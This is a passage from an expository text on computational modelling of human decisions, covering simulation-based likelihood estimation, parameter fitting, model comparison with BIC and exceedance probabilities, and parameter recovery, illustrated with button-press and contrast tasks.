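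With a single draw, the estimate of P(right) in the example is either 0.95 or 0.05, and it can change from run to run. With 10 draws, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.13 around the true value of 0.672, and with 100 draws, about 0.04. When Ostwald and colleagues plotted the log-likelihood of a simulated participant against the parameters, the surface was visibly uneven if they used only a few draws. A search for the highest point can then stop at a bump caused by sampling noise.

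Taking the logarithm also introduces bias. An estimate that is 0.13 too high raises the logarithm by 0.18, but one that is 0.13 too low reduces it by 0.21, so the errors do not cancel. With 10 draws, the logarithm in the example is on average about 0.02 too low. Over 300 such presses, this lowers the total by about 6 points, and an agent could lose a comparison for this reason alone. Collecting more trials makes the problem worse, because the bias in the total grows in proportion to the number of trials, while the random error grows only with its square root.

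Researchers who count matching presses directly, without treating τ separately, may find no matches, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add one to the number of both matches and draws. The estimate from 10 draws then can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09. A press with a true probability of one in a thousand gets a score about 4.5 points too high, so the bias now favours agents that make serious mistakes.

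Van Opheusden and colleagues measured the resulting error in simulations of a task in which people judge whether a patch tilts left or right. Their formula is the same as the one above in different notation. Their agent guesses on a fraction of trials instead of flipping its decision. Half of all guesses match the decision anyway, so guessing on 10% of trials is equivalent to τ = 0.05. With 600 trials, estimates of sensory noise were strongly biased when there were fewer than 20 draws per trial, and estimates of the guessing rate were inaccurate even with 100 draws per trial.

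An exact formula avoids these errors and, in Ostwald and colleagues' programs, sped up the calculation about 800-fold for the contrast task, 400-fold for the Bayesian learner and 200-fold for the Rescorla-Wagner learner. The exact factors depend on how they wrote the code. The two learners are deterministic, so running them also gives the correct probabilities, and the formula only saves time. To check one version of the contrast agent, the researchers simulated 59 datasets at each of 729 parameter settings and fitted all 43,000 or so datasets, starting each search from many different points. If the computing were 800 times slower, an hour of it would take about a month.

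Formulas can contain mistakes too, and running the agent is a good way to find them. Ostwald and colleagues checked their formulas against simulated presses before relying on them.

There is also a better way to count. Inverse binomial sampling, the method that van Opheusden and colleagues recommend, does not fix the number of draws in advance. For each trial, the researcher runs the agent until it makes the same press as the person. If this takes K runs, the estimate of the log-probability is

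−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)),

or zero if the first run matches. A match on the second run gives −1, and a match on the fourth gives −1.83. The estimate is correct on average. If p is the probability of a match, the term 1/k enters the sum only when the first k runs all miss, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The average of the sum is therefore (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …, and this series equals −ln p.

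For a press that the agent makes with probability p, the method needs 1/p runs on average, so common presses take few runs and surprising ones take more. The results are noisy. For 300 presses like the one in the example, the total has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so researchers have to repeat the procedure and average the results, or use a search method that tolerates noise. If the agent can never make the observed press, the program runs forever unless the researcher adds a small minimum rate of random responses or limits the number of runs. Continuous responses, such as the exact landing point of a throw, never match perfectly, so the researcher has to decide how close counts as a match.

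Inverse binomial sampling is most useful for agents too complicated for a formula that gives the probability of each choice. In one example from van Opheusden and colleagues, the agent plays a version of noughts and crosses in which four in a row wins. It searches through possible future moves, overlooks some features of the board at random, and drops moves that look much worse than the best one. A formula for the probability of its next move would have to account for every search it might have made. In simulations with 100 board positions, inverse binomial sampling accurately estimated the noise in the agent's evaluations. Taking a fixed 100 draws per position underestimated the noise and used about four times as much computing. Inverse binomial sampling was less accurate at estimating how often the agent overlooks a feature, with estimates that drifted towards the middle of the range treated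 as plausible in the parameter search.

### Agents with hidden states that change at random

Inverse binomial sampling requires an agent that can generate its next press given everything the person has done so far. This is difficult for an agent whose learning is noisy, because its current estimate depends on earlier disturbances that nobody recorded, and the person's later presses are evidence about those disturbances. For such agents, Ostwald and colleagues point to Bayesian filtering, which updates a probability distribution over the hidden state after every press.

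A particle filter does this by simulation. The researcher starts with, say, 1,000 copies of the learner. On each trial, every copy receives the person's last press and its outcome, updates its estimate, and adds its own random disturbance. Suppose τ = 0.05, 700 copies now favour the right button and 300 the left, and the person presses left. The estimated probability of that press is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32. The researcher then draws 1,000 new copies from the old ones, choosing each in proportion to the probability it gave that press. About 890 of the new copies favour the left. A second left press would now have a probability of about 0.85, ignoring the outcome of the first press and any new disturbances. The filter can therefore attribute a run of unexpected presses to one disturbed estimate.

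With 1,000 copies and 300 trials, one evaluation of the likelihood takes 300,000 updates, and fitting needs many evaluations. The filter works badly after a press that almost no copy predicted, because nearly all the new copies then come from a few old ones, and the result depends heavily on which copies happened to be there. Avoiding this takes far more copies when the agent has many hidden quantities. The estimated likelihood is right on average, but its logarithm is again biased downwards.

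### Replacing the calculation with a neural network

The remaining methods do most of the computing before they are applied to the data. Fengler, Govindarajan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Likelihood approximation networks (LANs) for fast inference of simulation models* that neuroscientists consider too few models because they keep to those with a known likelihood, even when others might be better. In the drift-diffusion model, for example, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, which determines both the choice and the reaction time. The simplest version has a formula for the likelihood, but *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) points out that many extensions do not, including versions in which the boundaries move closer together over time or the parameters vary from trial to trial.

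To build a likelihood approximation network, the researcher simulates responses at many parameter settings and trains a neural network to return the approximate log-probability of a response given the parameters. The network then replaces the formula, and the rest of the analysis stays the same. *Simulation-Based Inference* describes a closely related method in which the network can learn from single trials, with one simulation per parameter setting. The researcher can then add up the network's outputs for however many trials a participant completed. This is convenient because researchers in this field often have to repeat an analysis for different numbers of trials, according to *Flexible and efficient simulation-based inference for models of decision-making*.

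Most of the computation goes into simulation and training, after which each evaluation is quick. But the network is reliable only for parameters and stimuli like those in its training data, and small errors accumulate. If its log-probabilities are all too low by 0.02, the total over 300 trials is again off by 6 points. Adding up the log-probabilities of single trials also assumes that the trials are independent given the parameters, which is true of the contrast agent. For the button task, the network would also need the learner's current estimate, or the history behind it, as an input.

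Amortised neural inference can estimate an agent's parameters without computing the likelihood. The researcher picks parameters at random from a plausible range, simulates a complete dataset, and repeats this many times. A neural network then learns from these simulations to map a dataset to a probability distribution over the parameters that could have produced it. "Amortised" means that the researcher trains the network once and can then analyse each new participant almost immediately.

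The network produces parameter estimates even for a participant who behaves unlike any simulated agent, and the estimates may not show that anything is wrong. The ranges it gives for the parameters can also be too narrow. In an example from *Simulation-Based Inference*, which used a simulator of three neurons with 31 parameters, the ranges from single networks missed the true values too often. Combining five networks largely solved this. The method also gives no likelihood for the observed presses, so comparing agents requires an additional procedure.

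*Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) deals with agents that make continuous responses, such as how far to throw a bean bag. To find its best action, the agent has to weigh its uncertainty about the target, the variability of its own movements and how heavily its cost function penalises each kind of error. For most cost functions this problem has no exact solution, so every evaluation of the likelihood would require a slow numerical search for what the agent would do.

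They therefore train a network to choose the agent's action from the agent's parameters and a sensory measurement. They draw possible target positions and movement errors, compute the average cost of the network's action, and adjust the network to reduce it, so they don't need a set of correct actions. The trained network then becomes part of an ordinary statistical model of the person's responses. Its output changes smoothly with the agent's parameters, so the researchers can estimate those parameters with fast methods that follow the slope of the likelihood. Training took 10 minutes, and drawing 20,000 samples of plausible parameter values for a dataset of 60 trials took 10 seconds.

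The network approximates only the participant's decision, not the researcher's inference, so the researcher can still examine the likelihood. Straub and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with a quadratic cost function, which has an exact solution, and recovered the parameters as well with the network as with the formula. However, they had to fix the sensory noise because they could not estimate it separately from the width of the prior using these data. The method requires an agent whose beliefs the researcher can easily sample from. It works for distances, durations and forces, but the current version does not handle circular quantities such as orientation. The network also learns to act optimally for whatever costs and beliefs the researcher specifies, so it is not suitable for modelling a person who follows a rule of thumb.

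### Why the formula is still worth having

Ostwald and colleagues accept that simulation lets researchers analyse many more agents, but argue that researchers should still study the likelihood. They think doing so helps clarify which assumptions connect the mechanism to the data, which parameters the data can distinguish, and where fitting will be difficult.

The contrast task shows an advantage of having a formula for the choice probabilities. At τ = 0.5, the formula gives P(right) = 0.5 whatever the values of σ and η, so the presses contain no information about either. When σ is very large, Φ stays close to 0.5 for every contrast difference, and the curve looks much as it does when τ is high. One line of algebra shows both problems. A researcher with only a simulator would have to find them by fitting many artificial datasets, and might attribute them to a poor search method or too few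 draws.

This argument is weaker for agents like the four-in-a-row player, for which nobody has a usable formula. Insisting on one would again limit researchers to the narrow choice of models that Fengler and colleagues complain about. Van Opheusden and colleagues sensibly suggest trying to derive the formula first, looking for a numerical approximation if that fails, and estimating the likelihood by simulation only if both fail. Even then, a simplified version of the agent often has a formula, and the researcher can first test the approximation on that version, as Straub and colleagues did with the quadratic cost.

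## Estimating parameters and choosing between agents

With a formula for the likelihood, a researcher can find the parameter values that best fit a person's data and then compare agents. The button task makes both steps easy to follow, because its Bayesian and Rescorla-Wagner learners differ mainly in how much weight they give older outcomes.

### Counting and correcting errors

Because the two payout probabilities add up to one, a win on the right and a loss on the left both favour the right button, and the other two outcomes count against it. Let e be 1 for an outcome that favours "right" and 0 for one that counts against it. The Bayesian learner only has to count. Before trial t, its estimate of the right button's payout probability is

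s(t) = (1 + number of 1s so far) / (t + 1).

At that point the learner has seen t − 1 outcomes. The formula adds one imaginary outcome of each kind because the learner starts each block treating every payout probability as equally likely. The first estimate is therefore 1/2.

The Rescorla-Wagner learner also starts at 1/2. With a learning rate of λ, its rule is

s(t) = s(t−1) + λ [e(t−1) − s(t−1)].

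The equivalence between the two learners mentioned earlier follows in two steps. Multiplying the Bayesian estimate by t + 1 gives one plus the number of 1s, and each trial adds e to this total, so (t + 1) s(t) = t s(t−1) + e(t−1). Dividing by t + 1 and rearranging gives

s(t) = s(t−1) + [e(t−1) − s(t−1)] / (t + 1),

which is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 1/(t + 1). Ostwald and colleagues use this result to answer a common objection to Bayesian theories, that the calculations are too complex for people to carry out. In this task, correcting errors and counting trials is enough.

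Suppose the first five outcomes are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The table shows the estimate for the right button at the start and after each outcome.

| Learner | Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, rate 1/(t + 1) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.571 |
| Constant rate of 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.755 | 0.829 | 0.580 | 0.406 |
| Constant rate of 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.572 | 0.515 |

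The Bayesian learner still favours the right button, while the learner with a rate of 0.3 now favours the left. A rate of 0.3 gives the latest outcome a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on, so two recent outcomes can outweigh three older ones. The Bayesian learner weights all outcomes equally, which is correct here because the payout probabilities stay the same for a whole block. If they changed without warning, old outcomes would be less relevant and a constant rate could work better.

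Only trials on which the learners disagree can distinguish them. When both decide on the right, each gives a right press a probability of 1 − τ, so the trial favours neither. When they disagree and τ is 0.1, the press is nine times as probable under one learner as under the other, a difference of 2.2 log units. The last row of the table suggests that a learner with a low constant rate disagrees with the Bayesian learner less often.

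Some disagreements between the learners have little to do with learning. After the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, the Bayesian learner's estimate is exactly 0.5, and the tie rule sends it left. The learner with a constant rate of 0.1 has an estimate of 0.518, so it goes right. If a person presses right at this point, that choice is evidence against the Bayesian learner only because of the tie rule.

### Finding the best-fitting values

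Maximum likelihood estimation finds the parameter values that make the person's choices most probable. For the Bayesian learner, this again only requires counting the presses that differ from the learner's decisions. If there are m mismatches in 300 presses, the likelihood is τᵐ(1 − τ)³⁰⁰⁻ᵐ, which is highest at τ = m/300. Thirty mismatches give an estimate of 0.1 and a log-likelihood of −97.5.

The best learning rate λ for the Rescorla-Wagner learner is the one that gives the fewest mismatches. The number of mismatches changes only when a change in λ reverses a decision, so the likelihood stays flat over small ranges of λ and then jumps. It is flat for all λ above 0.5, because a single outcome then always moves the learner's estimate to that outcome's side of 0.5, and the learner plays win-stay-lose-shift. A fitted λ of 0.67 therefore means only that the rate is above 0.5.

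Flat stretches and separate peaks can make a search program stop before it finds the best parameter setting. Ostwald and colleagues use the Nelder-Mead method, which keeps a small set of candidate settings and repeatedly replaces the worst with a better one. It can stop at a setting that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. They therefore run it from 100 evenly spaced starting points for models with one or two free parameters, and 125 for the contrast model, which has three, and keep the best result.

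Running the fit from many starting points makes the program more likely to find the best-fitting parameters, but these may still be poor estimates. In *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues fitted reinforcement learning models to ten datasets from people and animals, using both Nelder-Mead and optimisation methods from deep learning. The methods predicted choices about equally well but gave different parameter estimates. The deep-learning estimates were closer to the true values in simulations with little data, and more consistent when the same individuals repeated a task. Two laboratories using different methods could therefore report different learning rates for the same people, and they could not tell from the quality of the fit which rates to trust.

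### Priors and information from the group

Maximum likelihood needs no assumptions about which parameter values are plausible, but it can give extreme estimates when data are scarce. If someone makes no slips in 30 trials, the estimate of τ is 0, and the model then treats a slip on trial 31 as impossible. A prior distribution prevents this. A prior equivalent to ten earlier trials, one of them a slip, would give an estimate of 1/40, or 0.025. The prior matters less as data accumulate, and after 300 trials without a slip the estimate would be 1/310, or about 0.003.

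The prior can be quite vague. *Impaired Adaptive Learning in Chronic Pain Contributes to Apathy* starts its fits from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 6.25, on a scale that a sigmoid function converts to values between 0 and 1. For a learning rate, this puts about two thirds of the prior probability between 0.08 and 0.92. A narrower prior makes the estimates more stable, but it also pulls estimates for unusual people towards what the researcher expected.

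Researchers can also estimate the whole distribution of plausible parameter values instead of a single best value. Programs usually approximate this distribution by drawing thousands of samples from it, and Nehrer and colleagues describe sampling as the predominant approach in cognitive modelling. The samples would show directly that any learning rate above 0.5 fits a win-stay-lose-shift player equally well.

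Hierarchical estimation assumes that individual parameters come from a group distribution, and it estimates both together, so the other participants' data inform each person's prior. Suppose learning rates in the group have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and one person's own data suggest 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2. If both distributions are roughly normal, the combined estimate is 0.24. If more trials reduced the standard error to 0.05, it would be 0.36. Estimates for people with little data move closer to the group mean, which usually reduces the error. But where someone's data contain no information about a parameter, the estimate reflects the group more than the person.

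The usual version also assumes that everyone uses the same model. Piray, Dezfouli and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies*, point out that people whom another model describes better then influence the group's parameters as much as anyone else. If a researcher fitted a hierarchical Rescorla-Wagner model to the button task, the "average learning rate" would come largely from people whom the Bayesian learner describes better.

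Piray and colleagues' method estimates the parameters and each person's model together. It calculates the probability that a model produced a person's data, called the model's responsibility, and uses this to weight that person's parameters in the model's group average. For example, if three people have learning rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the Rescorla-Wagner model's responsibilities for them are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the plain average rate is 0.30 and the weighted average is 0.17, ignoring the prior on the group mean. They tested the method on simulated groups of 40 learners, 10 with a constant learning rate and 30 with a decreasing one, much like the two learners in the button task. Across their tests, its parameter estimates had smaller errors than those from separate fits or the usual hierarchical method.

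Hierarchical fitting pulls estimates towards each other, so they are no longer independent, and an ordinary t-test on them produces too many false positives. *The Effect of Reward Magnitude on Different Types of Exploration* makes the difference between conditions a parameter of the model itself. The original plan was to fit each condition separately and compare the estimates with standard tests, but this changed after reviewers raised the problem. The main results stayed the same.

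Ostwald and colleagues fit each person separately by maximum likelihood. They call this a pragmatic choice because it is simple and needs no priors, and do not claim it is generally better. They acknowledge that one participant's data cannot inform another's estimates and that later analyses treat each estimate as exact. For instance, a comparison of learning rates between patients and healthy volunteers would treat two estimates as equally precise even if one was a well-determined 0.2 and the other was 0.67 with a true value that could be anything above 0.5.

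### Charging for extra parameters

A model with more parameters can fit better just by adapting to accidents in the data. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, subtracts a penalty for this. In the form that Ostwald and colleagues use,

BIC = ℓ − (k/2) ln T,

where ℓ is the highest log-likelihood, k is the number of free parameters and T is the number of trials. Higher is better. Many programs multiply the whole expression by −2, so lower is better there and differences are twice as large. With 300 trials, each parameter costs half of ln 300, or 2.85 log units.

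In the button task, the Bayesian learner has one free parameter and the Rescorla-Wagner learner has two, so the Rescorla-Wagner learner wins the comparison only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than 2.85. If the Bayesian learner has 30 mismatches, a Rescorla-Wagner learner with 29 improves the log-likelihood by 2.2 and loses, while one with 28 improves it by 4.5 and wins. One fewer mismatch is enough when the Bayesian learner has 10, and three fewer are needed when it has 60. Whether someone is "best described by the Bayesian learner" can therefore depend on a few presses, so the size of the difference matters as well as its direction.

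BIC approximates the log marginal likelihood, which is the logarithm of the likelihood averaged over the prior. A flexible model fits well only in a small part of its parameter range, and the poor fits elsewhere lower the average. The range of good values for each parameter typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of trials. The logarithm of 1/√T is −½ ln T, which is the penalty for each parameter. BIC omits terms that depend on the prior and on the exact shape of the likelihood's peak. These terms neither grow nor disappear as trials accumulate.

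The derivation assumes that the likelihood has a smooth, rounded peak, but the Rescorla-Wagner likelihood has none in λ. For a win-stay-lose-shift player, every learning rate above 0.5 fits equally well. If all rates between 0.1 and 0.9, the range that Ostwald and colleagues search, are equally plausible beforehand, half of them fit as well as the best. The penalty for the learning rate should then be at most ln 2, or 0.7 log units, instead of 2.85. BIC therefore penalises these players' model by at least two log units too much, about the value of one press at τ = 0.1, which favours the Bayesian learner. The researchers say that the accuracy of the approximation needs scrutiny, and they use simulations to check how the whole procedure performs.

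The Akaike information criterion (AIC) instead subtracts one log unit per parameter, regardless of the number of trials. If adding a sensory bias improved the fit of the contrast model by two log units, AIC would therefore favour including it, but BIC would not. *Assessing the practical differences between model selection methods* compares methods based on predictive accuracy with methods based on marginal likelihoods, using simulated choices and response times. With 300 trials per condition, both kinds of method selected models almost optimally when the effects were moderate or large, so the choice of criterion matters most for small effects.

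Cross-validation measures predictive accuracy directly. In the button task, a researcher could estimate the parameters from nine blocks, compute the log-likelihood of the tenth, and repeat until every block has been left out once. A parameter that only captures chance patterns in the nine blocks will not help predict the tenth, so no separate penalty for complexity is necessary. Whole blocks are a natural unit to leave out because the learners start afresh in each one. However, the model must be fitted repeatedly, and the scores are noisy when there are few blocks.

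Reweighting samples from a single fit approximates the result of leaving out each observation, without refitting the model each time. *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* computes scores this way for every participant and model, then converts them into weights that add up to one. A model that scores two log units higher than its only rival gets a weight of 0.88. A correction for uncertainty in the scores then moves the weights away from 0 and 1.

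### From individuals to the group

The simplest group comparison adds up all participants' BIC values. This fixed-effects analysis assumes that one model applies to everyone, and a single participant can determine the result. If the data from 19 participants each favour agent A by one log unit and the data from the twentieth favour B by 25, the total favours B by six.

A random-effects analysis allows different people to use different models and estimates how common each model is. Ostwald and colleagues follow a procedure that Stephan and colleagues introduced in 2009 and Rigoux and colleagues refined in 2014. It uses the BIC values to calculate the probability that each person used each model, giving more weight to models that seem common in the group. It then adds up these probabilities over people to get a new estimate of how common each model is, and repeats the two steps until the estimates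 stop changing. In the example above, this analysis treats the twentieth person as an almost certain user of B and the other 19 as probable users of A.

The exceedance probability of a model is the probability that it is more common in the population than any of the others. To find it, the researchers draw a million sets of population shares that are plausible given the data and count how often each model has the largest share. But a model can come out ahead by chance when all of them are equally common. The protected exceedance probability corrects for this:

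PEP = P₀/m + (1 − P₀) × EP,

where m is the number of models, EP is the exceedance probability and P₀ is the probability, given the data, that all models are equally common. Before seeing the data, the procedure sets P₀ to one half. With three models, an EP of 0.95 and a P₀ of 0.2, the protected value is 0.83.

A model can get a high value even if most people don't use it or it is only slightly ahead. With enough participants, a model that 51% of people use would get a value close to 1 against a rival that 49% use. The result also depends on which models are compared, as the contrast task shows.

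### What the two studies found

The same 60 people took part in both of Ostwald and colleagues' experiments, but one person's data from the contrast task were lost because of a technical problem. All were psychology students aged 18 to 28, so "the population" in these results is narrow.

| | Contrast task | Button task |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59 | 60 |
| Random pressing | Best for 1 | Best for 0 |
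| Other agents | With sensory bias, best for 30; without bias, best for 28 | Bayesian, best for 44; Rescorla-Wagner, best for 16 |
| Group result | PEP of 0.84 with bias, 0.16 without | Bayesian learner clearly ahead |

In the contrast task, the model with a sensory bias also had the highest total BIC. It scored best for 30 people, against 28 for the model without bias, but its protected exceedance probability was 0.84 because the procedure takes into account how strongly each person's data favour a model. The model without bias is a special case of the model with bias, so it can never fit better and can score higher only because it has one parameter fewer. This limits its advantage for any one person to 2.85 log units, or odds of about 17 to 1. The model with bias has no such limit, so its advantage for some of the 30 people can be much larger than the other model's advantage for any of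 the 28.

Even so, 0.84 is modest support. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* treats values above 0.95 as strong evidence. The correction for chance also makes little difference here, because it guards against the possibility that all three models are equally common, and the data rule that out, with only one person in 59 pressing at random. The two serious models could still be equally common. If random pressing were left out and the other 58 people divided 30 to 28 with certainty, P₀ would be about 0.86 and the protected exceedance probability about 0.51. The actual exceedance probability would be somewhat higher, because the evidence for a bias is stronger than the head count suggests. Still, it is sounder to conclude that about half of these people show a measurable bias, and Ostwald and colleagues themselves describe the advantage of the model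 with bias as slight.

Among the 30 people whom that model described best, most estimated biases were between 0.1 and 0.2 of the maximum contrast difference, some to the left and some to the right. There is a gap around zero because a very small bias improves the fit too little to offset the penalty for an extra parameter, so people with such a bias are assigned to the other model. The gap therefore does not show that people come in two distinct types. Estimates of sensory noise were mostly between 0.1 and 0.6, and those of τ between 0 and 0.16.

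The result in the button task is clearer. The Bayesian learner had the highest total BIC and by far the highest protected exceedance probability. With 44 people against 16, its lead is unlikely to depend on which students happened to take part. The penalty and the tie rule could account for some of the lead, and because they affect everyone's scores in the same way, adding participants would not remove their effect.

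The 16 people in the Rescorla-Wagner group had estimated learning rates from 0.10 to 0.67, with a larger cluster at the low end and a smaller one at the high end. Those with rates above 0.5 are effectively win-stay-lose-shift players. The search allowed no rate below 0.10, so the best value for some people may be lower. As the constant rate approaches zero, the learner weights all the outcomes in a block almost equally and makes the same decisions as the Bayesian learner except after ties. The comparison therefore mainly separates people who give clearly more weight to recent outcomes from people who do not.

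### How many participants a comparison needs

In a 2025 article, Piray proposed a way to calculate the statistical power of such comparisons, meaning the chance that a study will identify the more common model. He concluded that about 60–80% of computational modelling studies have too little power. He also warned that fixed-effects comparisons can produce extremely high false positive rates.

Two commentaries dispute parts of Piray's analysis. *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies* welcomes the warning about fixed effects but argues that Piray pays too little attention to how strongly the population favours one model, which power depends on. It argues that the analysis fails to show the studies lacked power, without claiming that they had enough. *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection* argues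 that some of his assumptions make power look too low and others too high, and that the simulations of fixed-effects comparisons may have similar problems.

The objection about effect size is convincing, because the required sample size varies widely. Suppose there are two models and each person's data show for certain which one they use. If the sample splits 70% to 30%, about 20 people are enough for an exceedance probability of 0.95, before the correction for chance. A 55% to 45% split takes about 280. Sixty participants are therefore more than enough for the 44 to 16 split in the button task, but a split of 30 to 28, as in the contrast task, would take more than 2,000. Real studies need more people, since a few presses often decide which model a person is assigned. Adding trials makes these assignments more reliable, but finding out which of two almost equally common models is more common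 requires more people.

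## Checking by simulation what the data can recover

Fitting software returns a learning rate for anyone, including someone who presses buttons at random. Researchers check how far to trust these estimates by running the whole analysis on artificial participants whose parameters they have set. If the analysis doesn't recover those parameters, it is unlikely to estimate people's parameters correctly.

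### Recovering known parameters

In a parameter recovery test, the researcher picks parameter values, simulates an agent with those values doing the experiment, fits the same agent to the simulated choices, and compares the estimates with the true values. During the simulation, the agent receives the outcomes of its own presses, whereas in the likelihood calculation it receives the person's history. The simulated experiment should have the same payout probabilities and the same number of blocks and trials as the real one, because these all affect how precise the estimates are.

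If recovery is good, a plot of the estimates against the true values follows the diagonal. When it fails, the estimates may scatter widely, lie consistently too high or too low, pile up at the limits of the search range, or barely change when the true value does. Errors in two parameters can also be linked, so that when one estimate is too high the other is too low.

Many papers summarise recovery as the correlation between true and estimated values, which depends heavily on the range of true values. Suppose estimates of a learning rate have a typical error of 0.1. If the simulated rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is about 0.94. If they come from a group with a standard deviation of 0.05, it is about 0.45. The estimates are equally precise in both cases, but only the second correlation shows how well they could rank the people in that group. It is therefore worth simulating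 a wide range of values to find where recovery fails, and then the range covered by the participants' estimates.

For the Rescorla-Wagner learner in the button task, Ostwald and colleagues simulated 60 participants for each of the 81 combinations of nine learning rates (0.1 to 0.9) and nine levels of post-decision noise τ (0 to 0.5). They recovered rates between 0.1 and 0.3 well as long as τ was below 0.4. For true rates above 0.5, the average estimate depended mostly on τ and hardly changed with the true rate. More trials would not help, because all rates above 0.5 produce the same win-stay-lose-shift decisions in this task, a case of structural non-identifiability. Yet the fitted rates of real participants went up to 0.67. When the researchers simulated new data from each person's fitted values and estimated the parameters again, the estimates were more scattered for rates above 0.5 than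 for low rates. Estimates of τ were accurate on average.

The results for the contrast task were better. Without post-decision noise, the fits recovered the sensory bias well, and also the sensory noise when it was 0.7 or lower. With post-decision noise of τ = 0.5, they recovered neither. Almost all participants' estimates lie in the range where the method works.

### Why learning rate and choice noise are hard to separate

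Most models of learning use a softmax rule instead of τ, and this creates a different problem. Suppose a learner values both options at zero to begin with, chooses one of them and gets a reward of 1. The option's value is now equal to the learning rate. The probability of choosing it again is 1/(1 + exp(−βQ)), where Q is its value and β is the sensitivity to value (the inverse temperature). A rate of 0.2 with a sensitivity of 5 gives βQ = 1, and so does a rate of 0.5 with a sensitivity of 2. The two learners differ only after further rewards:

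| Rewards in a row | Rate 0.2, sensitivity 5 | Rate 0.5, sensitivity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.858 | 0.818 |
| 5 | 0.966 | 0.874 |

After two rewards, the two learners' values are 0.36 and 0.75, but their sensitivities largely cancel the difference. If the first learner generated the choices, each choice at this point favours it by only 0.006 log units on average, so a difference of five log units would take about 850 such choices. A choice after five rewards in a row is about nine times as informative, but such runs are rare when options give a reward half the time.

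In practical non-identifiability, different parameter values give different predictions, but the differences are too small to detect in the available data. *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models* (Spektor and Kellen, 2018) calls such models "sloppy", meaning that a change in one parameter can partly make up for a change in another.

Imprecise estimates make it harder to relate learning rates to other variables, such as age or symptoms. Ballard and McClure (2019), in *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability*, calculated how many participants a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between a learning rate and another variable. They found that the researcher needs about 136, which is 60% more than the 85 a standard power analysis suggests. One would expect an increase of that size if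 true and estimated learning rates correlated at about 0.79, which many researchers would consider good recovery.

### Better priors or a better experiment

One proposed remedy is to use the distribution of parameter estimates from an earlier dataset as the prior for a new one. Gershman suggested this in 2016 and reported more reliable estimates and better predictions. Spektor and Kellen tested this "empirical prior" on simulated learners, whose true parameters they knew. The task had two options and four blocks of 25 trials, and the priors came from the choices of 166 people. The priors did not systematically improve recovery, and in several cases made it worse when they did not match the simulated population.

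The example above shows why. If a prior makes rates from 0.2 to 0.5 and sensitivities from 2 to 5 plausible, it includes both learners in the table. It limits the range of each parameter separately, but the two can still change together with little effect on the choices. The priors also come from estimates with the same weakness. Spektor and Kellen then developed a fully Bayesian version that represents how parameters vary together, but it did not reliably improve recovery either when they tried it on choices between gambles.

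Changing the experiment worked better. For the simplest model, with one learning rate and one sensitivity, they simulated the original design and three variants. The table shows r², the share of variance that the true and estimated parameter values have in common, and the average width of the 95% interval as a share of the allowed range.

| Design | Learning rate: r² | Interval width | Sensitivity: r² | Interval width |
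|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 42% | 0.52 | 67% |
| Twice as many trials | 0.91 | 30% | 0.62 | 58% |
| Four options instead of two | 0.88 | 34% | 0.61 | 60% |
| Outcome of the unchosen option also shown | 0.90 | 30% | 0.64 | 58% |

Showing the outcome of the unchosen option helped about as much as doubling the number of trials, and it takes hardly any extra time. It may change how people learn, though, and the simulation assumed they learn equally fast from both outcomes. Sensitivity remained hard to estimate. Even with 2,000 trials, its interval covered a third of the allowed range on average, probably because learners with sensitivities of 30 and 50 make nearly the same choices. The true values in these simulations covered the whole range evenly, so r² would be lower in a group of similar people.

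Priors can still reduce the average error, as they do in hierarchical fitting. But finding out whether a particular patient learns slowly requires an experiment in which slow learners behave differently from noisy ones.

### Reaction times as extra data

Computerised tasks record reaction times anyway, and people tend to take longer when two options seem about equally good. Reaction times therefore carry some information about how much better the chosen option seemed, which a single choice doesn't show. This is most useful when someone almost always picks the better option, because their choices then stop changing while their reaction times may still be getting shorter.

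Researchers usually include reaction times by letting the difference in value determine how fast evidence accumulates in a drift-diffusion model. If the two learners in the earlier example are put into such a model, with the boundaries two units apart and standard noise, their average decision times after two rewards are 0.80 and 0.85 seconds. This difference is small compared with the normal variation in reaction times, but it gives the researcher a second source of information on every trial.

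Ballard and McClure found that using reaction times substantially improved the recovery of learning rates in simulations and in real data. In the simulations, combining reaction times with priors worked best. In the real data, where the priors may have been wrong, the priors interfered with the improvement.

The two-step task has been a common test case. On each trial, people make a first choice that leads to one of two further pairs of options. Each first choice usually leads to the same pair, but sometimes to the other. They then choose from that pair and win money or nothing. Researchers use the task to measure how much people plan ahead. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues reported low reliability for both the fitted parameters and simpler measures of planning, and proposed also using reaction times (*Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, 2019).

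Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, tested parameter recovery for an active inference agent. When they fitted the full version of the agent to choices alone, only one of its parameters had a correlation above 0.6 between true and recovered values. When they also fitted reaction times, the correlation was above 0.90 for three of the parameters that the two versions share, and above 0.67 for most of the others. The parameters that turn value differences into speed of accumulation remained harder to recover. They simulated 23 participants per model, the same number as in the real data, so these correlations are rather rough.

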